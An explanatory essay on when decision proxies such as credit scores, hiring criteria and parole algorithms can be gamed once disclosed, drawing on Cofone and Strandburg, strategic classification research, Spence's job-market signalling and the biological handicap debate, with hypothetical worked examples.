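# Why accurate decision proxies are usually hard to game, and when they are not

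## What is a decision proxy, and what counts as gaming one?

A decision proxy is an observable feature, or a score built from several features, that a decision-maker uses in place of what they want to know about a person. A lender cannot see whether an applicant will repay, so it looks at past repayments. Employers look at degrees and test scores, and parole boards look at arrest records. The ideal criterion is the quality or future conduct that the decision would be based on if anyone could observe it. The decision subject is the person whose loan, job or release is at stake.

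A proxy does not always match its ideal criterion. Roughly, a decision subject games a proxy when he or she changes it without changing the criterion and gets an unmerited favourable decision. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists have studied when people can do this.

### Why decisions rest on proxies

Some ideal criteria are hidden. An applicant may have no credible way to show that she is conscientious, or may prefer to conceal that she is not. Others can't be observed yet because they lie in the future. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants to know how well a candidate will perform. Past performance in a very similar job is a close proxy, but credible information about it is often hard to get, and a candidate without experience has none to offer. So employers use education, years of experience, test scores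 and an interviewer's sense of the candidate's energy or intelligence instead.

Even a criterion that looks concrete usually needs a proxy. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) call the ideal criterion the "key characteristic" and illustrate this with drunk driving. The offence concerns impairment, but the police measure alcohol in the breath or blood, which is a very close substitute for impairment but not the same thing.

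The alternative to using proxies is to treat everyone in a pool alike, as the United States does when it draws lots for diversity visas among applicants from the same country. Human judgment also relies on proxies. An interviewer who trusts her instincts infers a hidden quality from what she can observe, using rules that even she may not know and that vary more than a machine's.

### Three layers between the record and the criterion

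A single decision can involve several layers of proxies. Cofone and Strandburg show this with a hypothetical parole algorithm. The parole board wants to know whether a prisoner, if released, would commit a violent crime during the time they would otherwise have spent in prison. The algorithm uses prior arrests, prior employment, gang affiliation and behaviour in prison, which are three substitutions away from what the board wants to know.

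- **Recorded data stand for features.** A clerk may have mistyped the number of arrests. Informal work may be missing from the government database that supplies the employment history. An entry for "good behaviour" could be a count of broken rules or a guard's opinion, and either could be biased.
- **Features stand for a predicted outcome.** The algorithm combines the features by a formula that it has fitted to data about other people, and the result is an estimated likelihood of rearrest. The estimate may be wrong for this prisoner because the features omit something important, or because the data came from too few people or from people unlike him.
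- **The outcome stands for the ideal criterion.** Rearrest is not violent crime. Some offenders escape arrest, some people are likely to be rearrested because of where they live or their race even if they commit no crime, and many rearrests are for minor offences.

Designers can't easily avoid the last substitution by predicting violent crime directly, because nobody has a record of all violent crimes and who committed them, and rearrests for violent offences are rare enough that a model has little to learn from. They end up choosing between a less reliable prediction of something close to the criterion and a more reliable prediction of something further away. An algorithm could predict rearrest very well and still be a poor guide to violence, so a proxy's accuracy should be judged against the ideal criterion.

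A prisoner can change very little of this structure. The designer chose rearrest as the outcome, and a prisoner cannot change that choice even if he learns of it. He cannot change the formula either. He could in principle falsify the recorded data, but officials usually collect them, and few people can break into the databases that hold them. (Data that subjects supply themselves, such as those in a résumé, are easier to falsify.) He can, however, change some of the features. If he knows that good behaviour counts, and roughly how much, he can behave well until the hearing, though he cannot undo his past arrests. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that, for most automated decisions, a subject who wants a better result has to change the conduct that the features describe.

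### The two kinds of error

Suppose that 100 people apply for a loan, that 40 of them would repay it, and that the lender approves everyone whose credit score clears a threshold. None of the applicants yet knows what goes into the score. The decisions might fall out like this:

| | Lender approves | Lender refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Would repay (40)** | 32 true positives | 8 false negatives |
| **Would default (60)** | 6 false positives | 54 true negatives |

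A false positive is a favourable decision for someone who does not merit it, such as a loan to a person who will default. A false negative is an unfavourable decision for someone who merits better. "Positive" here means good for the decision subject. In police work, a "positive" often means that a system has flagged someone as a suspect, so for policing it is clearer to speak of missed offenders and flagged innocent people.

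The lender in the table makes 14 mistakes in 100 decisions, but that total does not show the proxy's error profile, which is how its errors divide between the two kinds and between social groups. If all eight of the creditworthy people whom the lender refused came from one ethnic group, the total would still be 14, but the profile would be very different. A high-quality proxy rarely makes either kind of error, though how rare the errors must be depends on the decision. It also matters when the errors were measured, because the figures above describe applicants who did not know what counted toward their score, and may not hold once everybody knows.

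### Gaming, genuine improvement and strategic error correction

When people learn what a decision is based on, they may change their behaviour to get a more favourable one. Whether this does harm depends on who they are and what else changes with the proxy.

Gaming moves a person out of the true negatives and into the false positives. For example, an applicant who would default on a loan borrows money from her brother for a week so that her bank balance looks healthy when the lender checks it. She gets the loan but is no more likely to repay it.

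Genuine improvement moves a person from the true negatives to the true positives. In an example from Cofone and Strandburg, someone learns that a credit score depends on paying debts on time and keeping borrowing low relative to salary, and starts doing both. Their motive is purely strategic, but they have become a safer borrower and now deserve the loan.

Strategic error correction moves a person from the false negatives to the true positives. A qualified job applicant might change the name on an application because the employer's algorithm has picked up a racial bias from earlier hiring decisions. Cofone and Strandburg also offer a case from their parole hypothetical, in which a prisoner with a drug addiction is likely to be rearrested for a drug offence but unlikely to hurt anyone. She lies about the addiction, so the algorithm underestimates her chance of rearrest and the board releases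 her. If the policy is to release prisoners who are not likely to be violent, the lie has produced the right decision. Whether an act is gaming or error correction therefore depends on whether the person merited the favourable decision all along, not on whether they were honest.

The three responses change the lender's table in different ways. If ten of the 54 true negatives game the score, approvals rise from 38 to 48 and errors rise from 14 to 24. If ten of them improve instead, approvals also rise to 48, but errors stay at 14 and the lender has ten more good customers. If five of the eight false negatives correct the mistake about them, approvals rise to 43 and errors fall to nine. A lender who saw approvals rise to 48 could not tell from that number whether applicants had gamed the score or become creditworthy, but the difference would show up later in the defaults.

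Scholars define gaming differently. Bambauer and Zarsky use the word neutrally, for any purposeful change that shifts an algorithm's estimate without changing the key characteristic. Suppose an insurer estimates health from food purchases and from a Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps. A customer who buys carrots, leaves them uneaten and straps the Fitbit to his dog is gaming, while one who starts to exercise and eat well is not. This definition also covers strategic error correction, and a sober driver who takes back roads on New Year's Eve to avoid police checkpoints. The driver would have passed the breath test anyway, so no decision goes wrong. Cofone and Strandburg are concerned with socially undesirable gaming, where the proxy becomes less informative and people get favourable decisions they don't deserve. This narrower sense is the useful one for judging whether a proxy will still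 work once people know about it, because a proxy doesn't become less informative when it stops making mistakes about qualified people.

The same distinction arises in strategic classification, the branch of machine learning that studies classifiers whose subjects change their features in response. The usual model is a game in which the decision-maker commits to a rule and the subjects then alter their observable features, at some effort or expense. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) explains that the classical version assumes the true label (would repay, would default) stays the same when the features change. Under that assumption, an unqualified person can't become qualified by changing their features, so every successful change they make is gaming.

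Newer models drop that assumption. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* recalculates each person's chance of being qualified from the changed features, using P(Y=1|X), the probability of being qualified given the features, as it stood before anyone reacted. If nine in ten people with a certain payment record repay, the model also gives someone who newly acquires that record a nine-in-ten chance. That is reasonable for someone who has learned to pay on time, but much less so for the applicant with her brother's money in her account. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) instead treats some feature changes as improvements and others as gaming, and allows one person to make both. The classifier receives only the reported features, and the designer must choose which of them to count so that a lender approves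 as many good loans as possible, including loans to people who have improved, and as few bad ones.

### Four gaming strategies

Bambauer and Zarsky sort gaming into four strategies, listed below. Their example from policing illustrates the first three. Officers in Operation Pipeline, a US project to catch drug couriers on major highways, looked for a car key alone on its ring (a sign of a rented or borrowed car), fast-food bags (a sign of driving without a break) and an air freshener (a sign of worry about smells).

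- **Avoidance** means staying out of the algorithm's reach altogether. Couriers leave the highway where police are often stationed and take another road.
- **Altered conduct** means changing behaviour so that the features look better even when someone records them correctly. The courier adds more keys to the ring and throws away the wrappers.
- **Obfuscation** means swamping the decision-maker with misleading cases. The drug ring sends out empty cars with a single key and rubbish on the back seat, so that officers waste their searches.
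- **Altered input** means misreporting the feature itself, as a taxpayer does who understates income on a tax return.

Some cases fit more than one category. Putting the Fitbit on the dog could count as altered input, because the steps are not the customer's, or as altered conduct, because the device correctly counts the dog's steps.

Cofone and Strandburg match each of these strategies to a link between their layers. Altered input targets the link between recorded data and features, and altered conduct targets the link between features and predicted outcome. They treat avoidance as a special case of altered conduct. They place obfuscation at the link between outcome and ideal criterion, which is in tension with their view that subjects can rarely affect that link. The decoy cars arguably belong at the link between features and predicted outcome, because they change how often a car that fits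 the profile contains drugs. The classification matters little, since Cofone and Strandburg think obfuscation is rarely practical and regard altered conduct as the main threat.

### "Gaming the system" as a reason for secrecy

The academic question grew out of a practical quarrel. People who lose a loan or face an investigation ask how the decision came about, and agencies and firms often reply that disclosure would let people "game the system". The US Internal Revenue Service scores tax returns to decide which ones to audit, and it keeps both the formula and the scores secret on this ground. Credit-scoring companies make a similar case for their own formulas. In Britain the Home Office refused to publish details of a tool that helped it review visitor visa applications, saying, as the Law Gazette reported, that publication would help "unscrupulous parties" to manipulate the immigration system.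 The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, gave Privacy International's *Shedding light on the DWP Part 2* a comparable reason for withholding the code and data categories of an algorithm that flags claimants for investigation. After years of campaigning the department did release operational details of its model for detecting fraudulent benefit claims, but with heavy redactions, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

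Cofone and Strandburg argue that an accurate proxy is usually hard to game because its accuracy comes from behaviour that is difficult to fake without the underlying quality.

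## Why would an accurate proxy be hard to game?

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that a proxy that rarely makes mistakes is usually causally connected to the ideal criterion. Decision subjects can't easily break this connection, because it is "hard to have one without the other". An unqualified person would find it very hard, and often impossible, to display the proxy feature. The causal connection would then explain both why the proxy is accurate and why it is hard to game.

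Their simplest example is a test of the skills that a job requires. Applicants with the skills do well on the test and later do well in the job, while applicants without them do badly at both. A few able people will panic or fall ill on the day, but if the test is a good one there won't be many of them. An applicant who lacks the skills gains little from learning that the test decides who gets the job, since the obvious way to pass is to acquire the skills, and then she is no longer unqualified. (Learning the questions in advance would be another matter.)

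The premise about causes is a hedged empirical generalisation. In their 2019 article, Cofone and Strandburg wrote that there is "usually some underlying reason" why a strong proxy tracks its criterion. Both articles support the premise only with examples, and neither reports how often an accurate proxy has a cause of this kind.

The premise about cost comes from signalling theory, the branch of game theory that studies how people convey hidden qualities. A feature is informative if people who have the quality can acquire it easily and people who lack it cannot. If it is easy for everyone, everyone acquires it, and if it is equally hard for everyone, whether people acquire it has nothing to do with the quality. A feature can be hard to acquire because it brings a disadvantage, even if it takes little effort. The 2019 article describes a hypothetical algorithm that flags air passengers who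 buy tickets at the last minute with cash. A drug courier could book two weeks ahead by credit card, but cash leaves less of a trail, and short notice may suit the trade. If so, couriers can look innocent only by smuggling less efficiently.

A proxy also tends to be inaccurate when it relies on a feature that is easy to display. People display such a feature for many reasons unrelated to the criterion, so the proxy produces false positives even if nobody is trying to game it. Some inaccurate proxies are still hard to game. A postcode may be a poor guide to whether a prisoner will turn violent, but it is very hard to change, and nobody can change their age.

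### Five years of volunteering or ten hours

The main example in the 2026 article is an NGO that wants staff who are devoted to community service and looks for volunteering on applicants' records. One version of its rule requires ten hours of volunteering a week for five years, or about 2,600 hours. Another requires only a single ten-hour stint. People without such devotion seldom keep up the longer commitment, and few of them would do five years of charity work to improve their chances of getting one job. Ten hours is much weaker evidence of devotion, because people also volunteer that much to impress someone, get into a good college or complete a community service sentence.

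Cofone and Strandburg give no figures, so the ones below are hypothetical. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 200 of them are committed to community service. An hour of volunteering costs an uncommitted person $20, and the job is worth $20,000 more to them than their next best option.

| | Committed who pass (of 200) | Uncommitted who pass (of 800) | Share of passes deserved | Cost of faking |
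|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Long rule** | 120 | 8 | 94% | $52,000 |
| **Short rule, before applicants know it** | 180 | 320 | 36% | $200 |
| **Short rule, once applicants know it** | 200 | 800 | 20% | $200 |

The short rule is inaccurate even before the NGO announces it. It produces 340 mistakes, while rejecting everybody would produce only 200. Once the NGO announces the rule, an uncommitted applicant can spend $200 to gain $20,000, so everyone passes, and the share of passes that are deserved falls to 20%, the share of committed people in the pool. Of the 500 extra people who now pass, 480 have gamed the rule and 20 are committed applicants whom the NGO would otherwise have wrongly refused.

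Announcing the long rule has no such effect, because an uncommitted applicant would have to spend $52,000 to gain $20,000. The few who pass anyway had other reasons to volunteer.

However, the long rule is not especially accurate. It has too many false negatives to be a high-quality proxy, since it refuses 80 of the 200 committed applicants (40%), perhaps because they had small children or a second job. It resists gaming because uncommitted people rarely pass it, but a proxy can keep out uncommitted people and still refuse many who deserve to pass. So the example supports the claim that resistance to gaming goes with few false positives, which is narrower than the general claim about accuracy.

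The rule also requires more volunteering than is needed to deter faking. At $20 an hour, faking stops being profitable at 1,000 hours, which is just under two years of volunteering. The remaining three years add a safety margin, but they probably also exclude more people who are committed.

How much margin the NGO needs depends on the stakes. If the job paid $12,000 a year more than the alternative and lasted five years, it would be worth $60,000, and an uncommitted person could fake the long rule and come out $8,000 ahead, even though the rule and its past error rates were unchanged. The 2019 article makes the general point that people weigh the cost of gaming against the value of a better decision, discounted by the chance that the attempt will fail. If the NGO had only 50 posts and drew lots among the 128 people who passed the long rule, each would have about a 39% chance. A job would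 then have to be worth about $133,000 before anyone would volunteer for five years just to enter the draw. The short rule would still be worth gaming. Even with all 1,000 applicants in the draw, a 5% chance of $20,000 is worth $1,000, five times the cost of ten hours.

The example also depends on timing and verification. People who apply this year can't change how much they volunteered over the past five years, so only applicants who plan far ahead can game the proxy by actually doing the hours. Forging a letter from a charity takes much less effort than volunteering for 2,600 hours, so if the NGO doesn't check such letters, the effort of real volunteering won't deter gaming. The 2019 article makes the point about verification using college grades. A student can't get good grades in software engineering without learning the material unless she falsifies them, and an employer can detect that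 by asking the university for a transcript.

### When nobody has had a reason to fake

In the hypothetical pool, only eight of the 800 uncommitted people had volunteered for five years. The obvious explanation is the time it takes, but the number could have a different cause.

Suppose the NGO finds that 120 of the 200 committed applicants subscribe to a free newsletter about local charities, and that only eight of the 800 others do. Subscribing then has the same error rates as a proxy as five years of volunteering. Caring about charities even causes people to subscribe. But anyone can subscribe in a minute, and most of the uncommitted applicants haven't because they had no interest in the newsletter and didn't know it mattered. If the NGO announces the rule, all 1,000 will subscribe within a week.

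A low rate of false positives therefore has two possible explanations. Unqualified people who lack the feature may have found it too hard to acquire, or they may never have had a reason to want it. Error rates cannot distinguish between the two, because they measure how many unqualified people displayed the feature, not how hard it would have been for the rest to do so.

Cofone and Strandburg would presumably answer that the newsletter is a rare case. The 2019 article describes a software company that screens applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines, and treats the screen as easy to game partly because subscriptions are a weak guide to engineering skill. The 2026 article accepts that a proxy can be both accurate and gameable if the correlation is "nearly perfect and incidental", where incidental means that subjects can easily break it. For example, if only members of a gang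 use a certain hideout, the gang can simply move. On this view, the newsletter would be the same kind of exception, and the general rule would hold as long as such exceptions are few.

Their number probably depends on how the designer found the proxy. An employer who thinks up criteria will tend to choose ones with an evident reason behind them, whereas a machine-learning system that searches thousands of features may pick any that correlate with good performance. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) builds a mathematical model of hiring around this difference. In the model, a firm wants to hire high-talent applicants and can observe two features. The causal feature makes workers more productive, and high-talent applicants can acquire it more easily than low-talent ones. The correlational feature has no effect on productivity, and anyone can change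 it with almost no effort.

While the firm keeps its algorithm secret, applicants know that some correlational feature counts but not which one, so they don't try to change it, and it helps separate high-talent applicants from low-talent ones. When the firm publishes the algorithm, low-talent applicants copy the feature and it loses its predictive power. According to Wang and colleagues, a firm would want such a feature when high-talent applicants can acquire the causal feature only slightly more easily than others, so that it doesn't separate the two groups. If that is right, designers will rely most on easily copied correlations where they lack a good proxy that is hard to copy, and measured accuracy will be least informative about gaming in those cases.

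In the model, the algorithm as a whole can predict better after publication than it did in secret. Once the easily gamed feature no longer distinguishes applicants, high-talent applicants have to invest more in the causal one to stand out. If improving that feature is sufficiently easier for them than for low-talent applicants, it separates the two groups completely. The accuracy that remains after publication comes from the feature that is harder to improve, as Cofone and Strandburg would expect, but an observer who knew only the secret algorithm's error rate couldn't have told how much of its accuracy came from that feature.

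There is a similar gap in the list of conditions that Cofone and Strandburg set for gaming. In both articles, disclosure can cause serious gaming only if all four of these hold:

- The proxy is loose enough to leave some room for gaming.
- The disclosure concerns features that subjects can change.
- Changing them is worth the cost.
- The change makes the subject look more deserving without making them so.

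The newsletter meets the last three conditions. Whether it meets the first depends on what "loose" means. If it means that the proxy makes many errors, the condition isn't necessary, because the newsletter produces fairly few false positives and disclosure still ruins it. If it means that people can break the proxy's link to the criterion, the newsletter meets the condition, but nobody can establish that from error rates alone without knowing why the uncommitted applicants don't subscribe.

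### Accuracy before and after people know the rule

The claim that accurate proxies are hard to game has two readings, depending on when someone measured the accuracy.

Computer scientists who work on strategic classification often measure a classifier's accuracy after people have responded to it. *Strategic Classification* (2015) starts from the worry that a classifier loses its accuracy once it is open to public scrutiny, which is the opposite of Cofone and Strandburg's thesis. This worry is an application of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper models classification as a game in which the decision-maker succeeds when the verdict on the subject's altered features matches what the original features deserved. In experiments on real data, classifiers designed for this game were more accurate than standard ones even when there was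 little gaming.

If accuracy means accuracy after everyone has responded, Cofone and Strandburg's thesis is close to true by definition. Every unqualified person who games the rule successfully counts as an error, so few such people can have gamed a rule with few errors. An accurate rule may still be gamed later, because the stakes may rise or people may take years to find an easy method. But on this reading, a decision-maker can't use the thesis to predict whether a secret rule would stay accurate once published, because the rule must be published before its accuracy can be measured.

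On the other reading, accuracy is measured on people who did not know what counted. The thesis is then an empirical claim, and a useful one if true. This reading also fits how decision-makers usually get their figures. Cofone and Strandburg's later article in the law journal JIPEL (2026) lists several ways to estimate an error profile: using the data that trained or tested an algorithm, reviewing a sample of cases more intensively, or checking whether past decisions turned out well. If the rule has been secret, the figures from all of these methods describe people who had no chance to respond to it in detail. Cofone and Strandburg therefore rely on the empirical claim when they infer from a low error rate that a decision-maker can normally disclose its rule.

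In practice, many proxies fall between the two readings because people guess which features matter. The 2019 article points out that some features are so plainly relevant that subjects don't need to be told. A person who hopes to work for a charity can work out that volunteering will look good, but nobody would guess that the newsletter matters. One way to tell the two explanations for a low false-positive rate apart is to check whether unqualified people already had a good reason to display the feature. If they had one but still didn't display the feature, it is probably hard to fake.

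Heinz and Schumacher (2017), in *Signaling cooperation*, tested whether social engagement on a résumé, such as volunteering, reveals how well someone cooperates. In a summary for CEPR, an economic research network, they note that such engagement is voluntary and takes leisure time, and that people usually list it where employers can see it. They collected students' current résumés and had the students play a public goods game, in which each member of a group of three decides how many of 20 tokens to give to a common pool. The more engagement a résumé showed, the more its owner contributed, and the relationship was strong. Students have an obvious reason to put volunteering on a résumé, so the result suggests that the proxy can stay informative when people expect it to count. It is weaker evidence about a published rule, because a known threshold that decides who gets the job creates more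 temptation to game the proxy than an employer's general approval of volunteering does.

American medical schools generally expect applicants to demonstrate altruism, and applicants presumably know this, so they have a reason to volunteer even if they aren't altruistic. *Medical student volunteerism and interest in working with underserved and vulnerable populations* nevertheless found that students in the top third for volunteering before medical school had about 4.3 times the odds of a definite interest in working with these populations, compared with students in the bottom third. The estimate adjusts for age, admission test score, race and ethnicity, and whether the student had a graduate degree. It is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 12.4), and it measures students' stated interest, not where they later worked. Still, if most applicants had padded their volunteering records to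 the same degree, those records should have had little relationship to interest.

Volunteering that takes less time seems more responsive to incentives. For *Understanding motivations behind medical student involvement in COVID-19 pandemic relief efforts* (2022), Bellomo, Prasad and colleagues surveyed 599 students at 23 American medical schools in the spring of 2020. Most of those who volunteered did so away from patients. Among third-year students, who still had to apply for residency (the hospital training that follows medical school), 80.7% had volunteered, compared with 53.4% of fourth-years, who already had their places. Bellomo and colleagues suggest that the wish to strengthen an application may explain the gap. If that wish explained the whole gap, about a third of the third-year volunteers would not have volunteered without it. But the two groups may have differed in other ways,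 such as how much free time they had, and a student who volunteers partly for her career may also care about patients. Volunteers rated community service as a reason for volunteering at an average of 4.75 out of 5.

Together, these studies make it plausible that a sustained record of volunteering is harder to fake than a brief one. A direct test would need to compare the same proxy before and after a decision-maker announces it, and none of these studies does that.

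### Why gaming matters most for middling proxies

Cofone and Strandburg think gaming is a serious reason for secrecy mainly when a proxy is of middling quality. Another set of hypothetical figures for the same 1,000 applicants helps explain why.

| Quality of proxy | Committed who pass (of 200) | Uncommitted who pass (of 800) | Share of passes deserved | Share deserved if everyone learns to pass |
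|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 190 | 8 | 96% | 20% |
| **Middling** | 150 | 160 | 48% | 20% |
| **Low** | 100 | 400 | 20% | 20% |

The low-quality proxy is no better than a coin toss, so gaming can't make it less informative. The middling proxy is informative, but its connection to the criterion is loose enough that people may be able to exploit it. Gaming could do the most damage to the high-quality proxy, where the share of deserved passes would fall from 96% to 20%. That proxy is safe only if its accuracy comes from something hard to fake rather than from an incidental link.

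They dismiss gaming of low-quality proxies for a slightly different reason, arguing that such a proxy wrongly refuses so many qualified people that someone who learns to pass it may well be correcting an error. How often that happens depends on who is in the pool. The low-quality proxy in the table refuses 100 committed people and 400 uncommitted ones, so if everyone who was refused learns to pass, there will be four cases of gaming for every correction. The extra false positives could also do harm where each one is serious, as when a parole board releases a violent prisoner. Even so, it would make little sense to keep a proxy secret if it does no better than chance, because a public lottery would do just as well and nobody could game it.

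They also claim that if a middling proxy's errors are evenly balanced between false positives and false negatives, and between social groups, there is no general reason to expect more gaming than error correction. In their view, a decision-maker who wants secrecy should then have to explain why gaming would dominate. But the people who might game a proxy are the true negatives, and an error profile doesn't count them because they are classified correctly. The middling proxy in the table has error rates of 25% for committed applicants and 20% for uncommitted ones, which leaves 50 committed people with an error to correct and 640 uncommitted people with something to gain from gaming. Error correction would outweigh gaming only if the committed found the feature much easier to acquire. Where most applicants are unqualified, the decision-maker's worry about gaming is more reasonable than the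 balanced error rates suggest.

In their view, lopsided errors also help show whether a decision-maker's concern about gaming is sincere. A proxy with many false positives and few false negatives, like the ten-hour rule, leaves much room for gaming and little for error correction. But a decision-maker who tolerates so many undeserved passes evidently doesn't mind them much, so its sudden concern about gaming deserves suspicion. The concern is more credible when a proxy has few false positives and many false negatives, because the designer seems to have tried to keep unqualified people out. The five-year rule has this pattern in the figures above. An NGO using it could most sincerely worry about gaming, but an uncommitted applicant would lose $32,000 by gaming the rule.

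If a proxy is less accurate for a disadvantaged group, members of that group may find it easier to game. Cofone and Strandburg regard some gaming of this kind as acceptable if disclosing the rule puts pressure on the designer to fix the disparity. They are more worried that members of a dominant group, for whom the proxy is more accurate and harder to game, may have enough money to game it anyway. Publishing the rule could then widen the gap between the groups until someone improves the proxy.

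## Must the behaviour be costly, or only costlier for the unqualified?

The NGO's five-year rule is hard to game because volunteering takes so much time, but a reliable proxy doesn't have to burden honest applicants. That burden does no good in itself. A proxy separates the qualified from the unqualified when the burden of acquiring the feature outweighs the value of a favourable decision for the unqualified, but not for the qualified.

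### Spence's two groups of workers

The standard model comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Spence compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because an employer can't tell beforehand how productive an applicant will be and may not find out until some time after hiring.

His example has two groups of workers. Each worker in the low group produces 1, each in the high group produces 2, and the employer pays people what it expects them to produce. Applicants can acquire any amount of education, y. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but it costs a low-group worker y and a high-group worker only y/2, counting time and unpleasantness as well as money.

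Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least r units of education and 1 to everyone else. Nobody gains by exceeding r or by stopping part of the way, so each applicant acquires either r units or none.

- A low-group worker ends up with 1 without education and 2 − r with it, so they stay out if r is more than 1.
- A high-group worker ends up with 1 without education and 2 − r/2 with it, so they acquire it if r is less than 2.

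Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly. If r is 1.5, a low-group worker who acquired the education would end up with 0.5 and a high-group worker with 1.25, whereas either would get 1 without it. The employer then finds that everyone with the education produces 2 and everyone without it produces 1, which confirms the belief behind the rule. Spence calls this an equilibrium. The proxy is accurate in the more demanding sense, because it still works after applicants have learned the rule and responded to it.

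The favourable decision is worth 1 here, the difference between the two wages. More generally, if it is worth G, and a unit of education costs the low group a and the high group b, the requirement must lie between G/a and G/b. When a and b are equal, the two limits coincide and no requirement separates the groups. Some hypothetical costs show the pattern for a decision worth 1:

| Cost of the feature to the unqualified | Cost to the qualified | Who acquires it |
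|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | Only the qualified |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Everyone |
| 5 | 5 | Nobody |
| 1.5 | 0 | Only the qualified |

A useless proxy stays useless if the feature becomes ten times more costly for everyone. Making the feature free for the qualified does no harm.

Employers may go on demanding a feature that carries no information. Suppose half the applicants belong to the low group and y units of education cost everyone y. The employer pays 1.5, the average output, to applicants with at least 0.4 units of education, and 1 to those with less. Everyone acquires 0.4 units, because 1.5 − 0.4 is more than 1. The employer finds that educated workers produce 1.5 on average, as it expected, but it never hires an uneducated worker, so it can't find out whether they would produce more than 1 on average.

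A cost difference is necessary in Spence's model but not sufficient. If people can get only one or three units of education, three units would cost a high-group worker 1.5, which is more than the extra wage. One unit would cost a low-group worker exactly the extra wage, so it wouldn't deter them. Neither amount separates the groups, even though education costs one group twice as much as the other. The cost difference also has to depend on the quality being judged. Spence notes that a feature may be cheaper to acquire for people who would be good at one kind of job but not for people who would be good at another.

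Once a requirement is high enough to keep the low group out, raising it further doesn't sort people any better and only increases the high group's signalling costs. If half the workers in the example are in the low group, everyone would be better off without signalling, because they would all earn 1.5. A proxy can therefore be perfectly accurate and impossible to game profitably, yet leave every decision subject worse off than if the employer had ignored it.

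### Signals and indices

Spence calls a feature a signal if the subject can change it and an index if they can't. Education is a signal. Race and sex are indices, and so is age, which changes but not by choice. A police record is also an index by the time someone applies for a job.

Some features are indices only because changing them isn't worth the money. Spence's example is owning a house, which a lender may take as a good sign. People can buy houses, but buying one just to impress a lender costs far more than the benefit is worth, so in the loan market ownership works like a fixed trait. Whether a feature is an index therefore depends on the stakes, since a feature that nobody would change for a small loan might be worth changing for a very large one.

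Cofone and Strandburg use the same distinction but ask specifically whether a person could alter the feature after learning that it counts. An employer who prefers tall people for restocking shelves can say so without risk of gaming, because an applicant who is 5'1" can't grow. Decision-makers can misjudge whether people can alter a feature, as they have with polygraphs. People can reportedly learn to control their blood pressure, breathing and sweating with fairly little effort, and many states other than lying also affect them, but the theory behind polygraphs treats them as indices of lying that the subject doesn't control.

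Signals vary in how much they reveal. In another of their examples, an employer wants to promote someone who will work hard as a supervisor. Any employee can promise to work hard, which game theorists call "cheap talk". Working hard for several weeks after the employer announces the vacancy is better evidence, because it takes effort and shows that the employee is at least capable of it. But a lazy employee can keep it up until the promotion is granted. Those weeks are probably harder for a lazy employee than for a diligent one, but still worth the effort to get the promotion.

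An index such as sex can't be gamed, but it can raise the cost of a signal for some people. In an extension of Spence's model, men and women are equally productive and face the same education costs, but the employer requires 1.1 units of education from men and 1.9 from women. Both requirements lie between 1 and 2, so each perfectly separates more productive workers from less productive ones, and the employer's experience never contradicts either. Proving the same productivity costs a productive woman 0.95 and a productive man 0.55. The error profile would not reveal this difference because neither requirement misclassifies anyone.

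### The handicap dispute in biology

Biologists have argued for half a century about whether signals must be costly to be reliable. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, according to which animal signals are reliable because they are costly. On this view, a peacock's train is reliable evidence of his quality because a weak male couldn't bear the burden. The idea became widely accepted after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 and concluded that any trait which signals quality "must be a handicap".

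Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, argue that Grafen misread his own model. In it, males in poor condition lose more by displaying than males in good condition. A weak male who displayed as intensely as a strong one would reduce his chance of survival by more than the extra matings were worth. This potential loss, rather than what strong males actually lose by displaying, keeps the display honest. The difference can also lie in the benefits. In Charles Godfray's model of chicks begging for food, honesty depends on some chicks gaining more from being fed than others. Számadó and colleagues therefore prefer to speak of trade-offs, in which a signaller must lose in one respect to gain in another, and the balance of loss and gain differs between signallers.

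Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) support them with a mathematical proof in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. Their proof splits the effect of signalling on an animal's fitness into the cost to an honest signaller and the effects of asking for more or less than its quality warrants. Honesty requires only that asking for more or less leaves the signaller worse off. The cost to honest signallers can be positive, zero or negative, and if it is negative they benefit from the signal whatever the response. Grafen's model produced costly signals partly because he assumed that the lowest-quality animals have no signalling costs and that costs always rise with the intensity of the signal, which together rule out cost-free honest signals.

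The same research group tested the idea on people. For *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022), 196 students in Budapest played a game in which a sender of high or low quality chose one of two meaningless symbols, and a receiver who saw only the symbol decided whether to hand over a resource. Senders earned 1,200 forints if they got it. Receivers earned the same for giving to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. The researchers varied how much more one symbol cost than the other, and for whom:

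| Extra cost of the dearer symbol | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 forints for everyone | 56% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low-quality senders, 200 for high-quality senders | 71% | 58% |

Receivers did better than chance only when the extra cost was higher for low-quality senders, not when it was the same for everyone. The researchers also varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the more expensive symbol, used it for free or received 100 forints for using it. This made no significant difference to honesty, which was 60%, 57% and 59% respectively.

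The cost difference still had only a modest effect, since receivers guessing at random would have been right half the time. By the last rounds, more than 90% of low-quality senders avoided the costlier symbol, as the theory predicts, but so did about a third of high-quality senders. The experiment supports the claim about which kind of cost matters, but it doesn't show that a cost difference is enough to make a proxy highly accurate.

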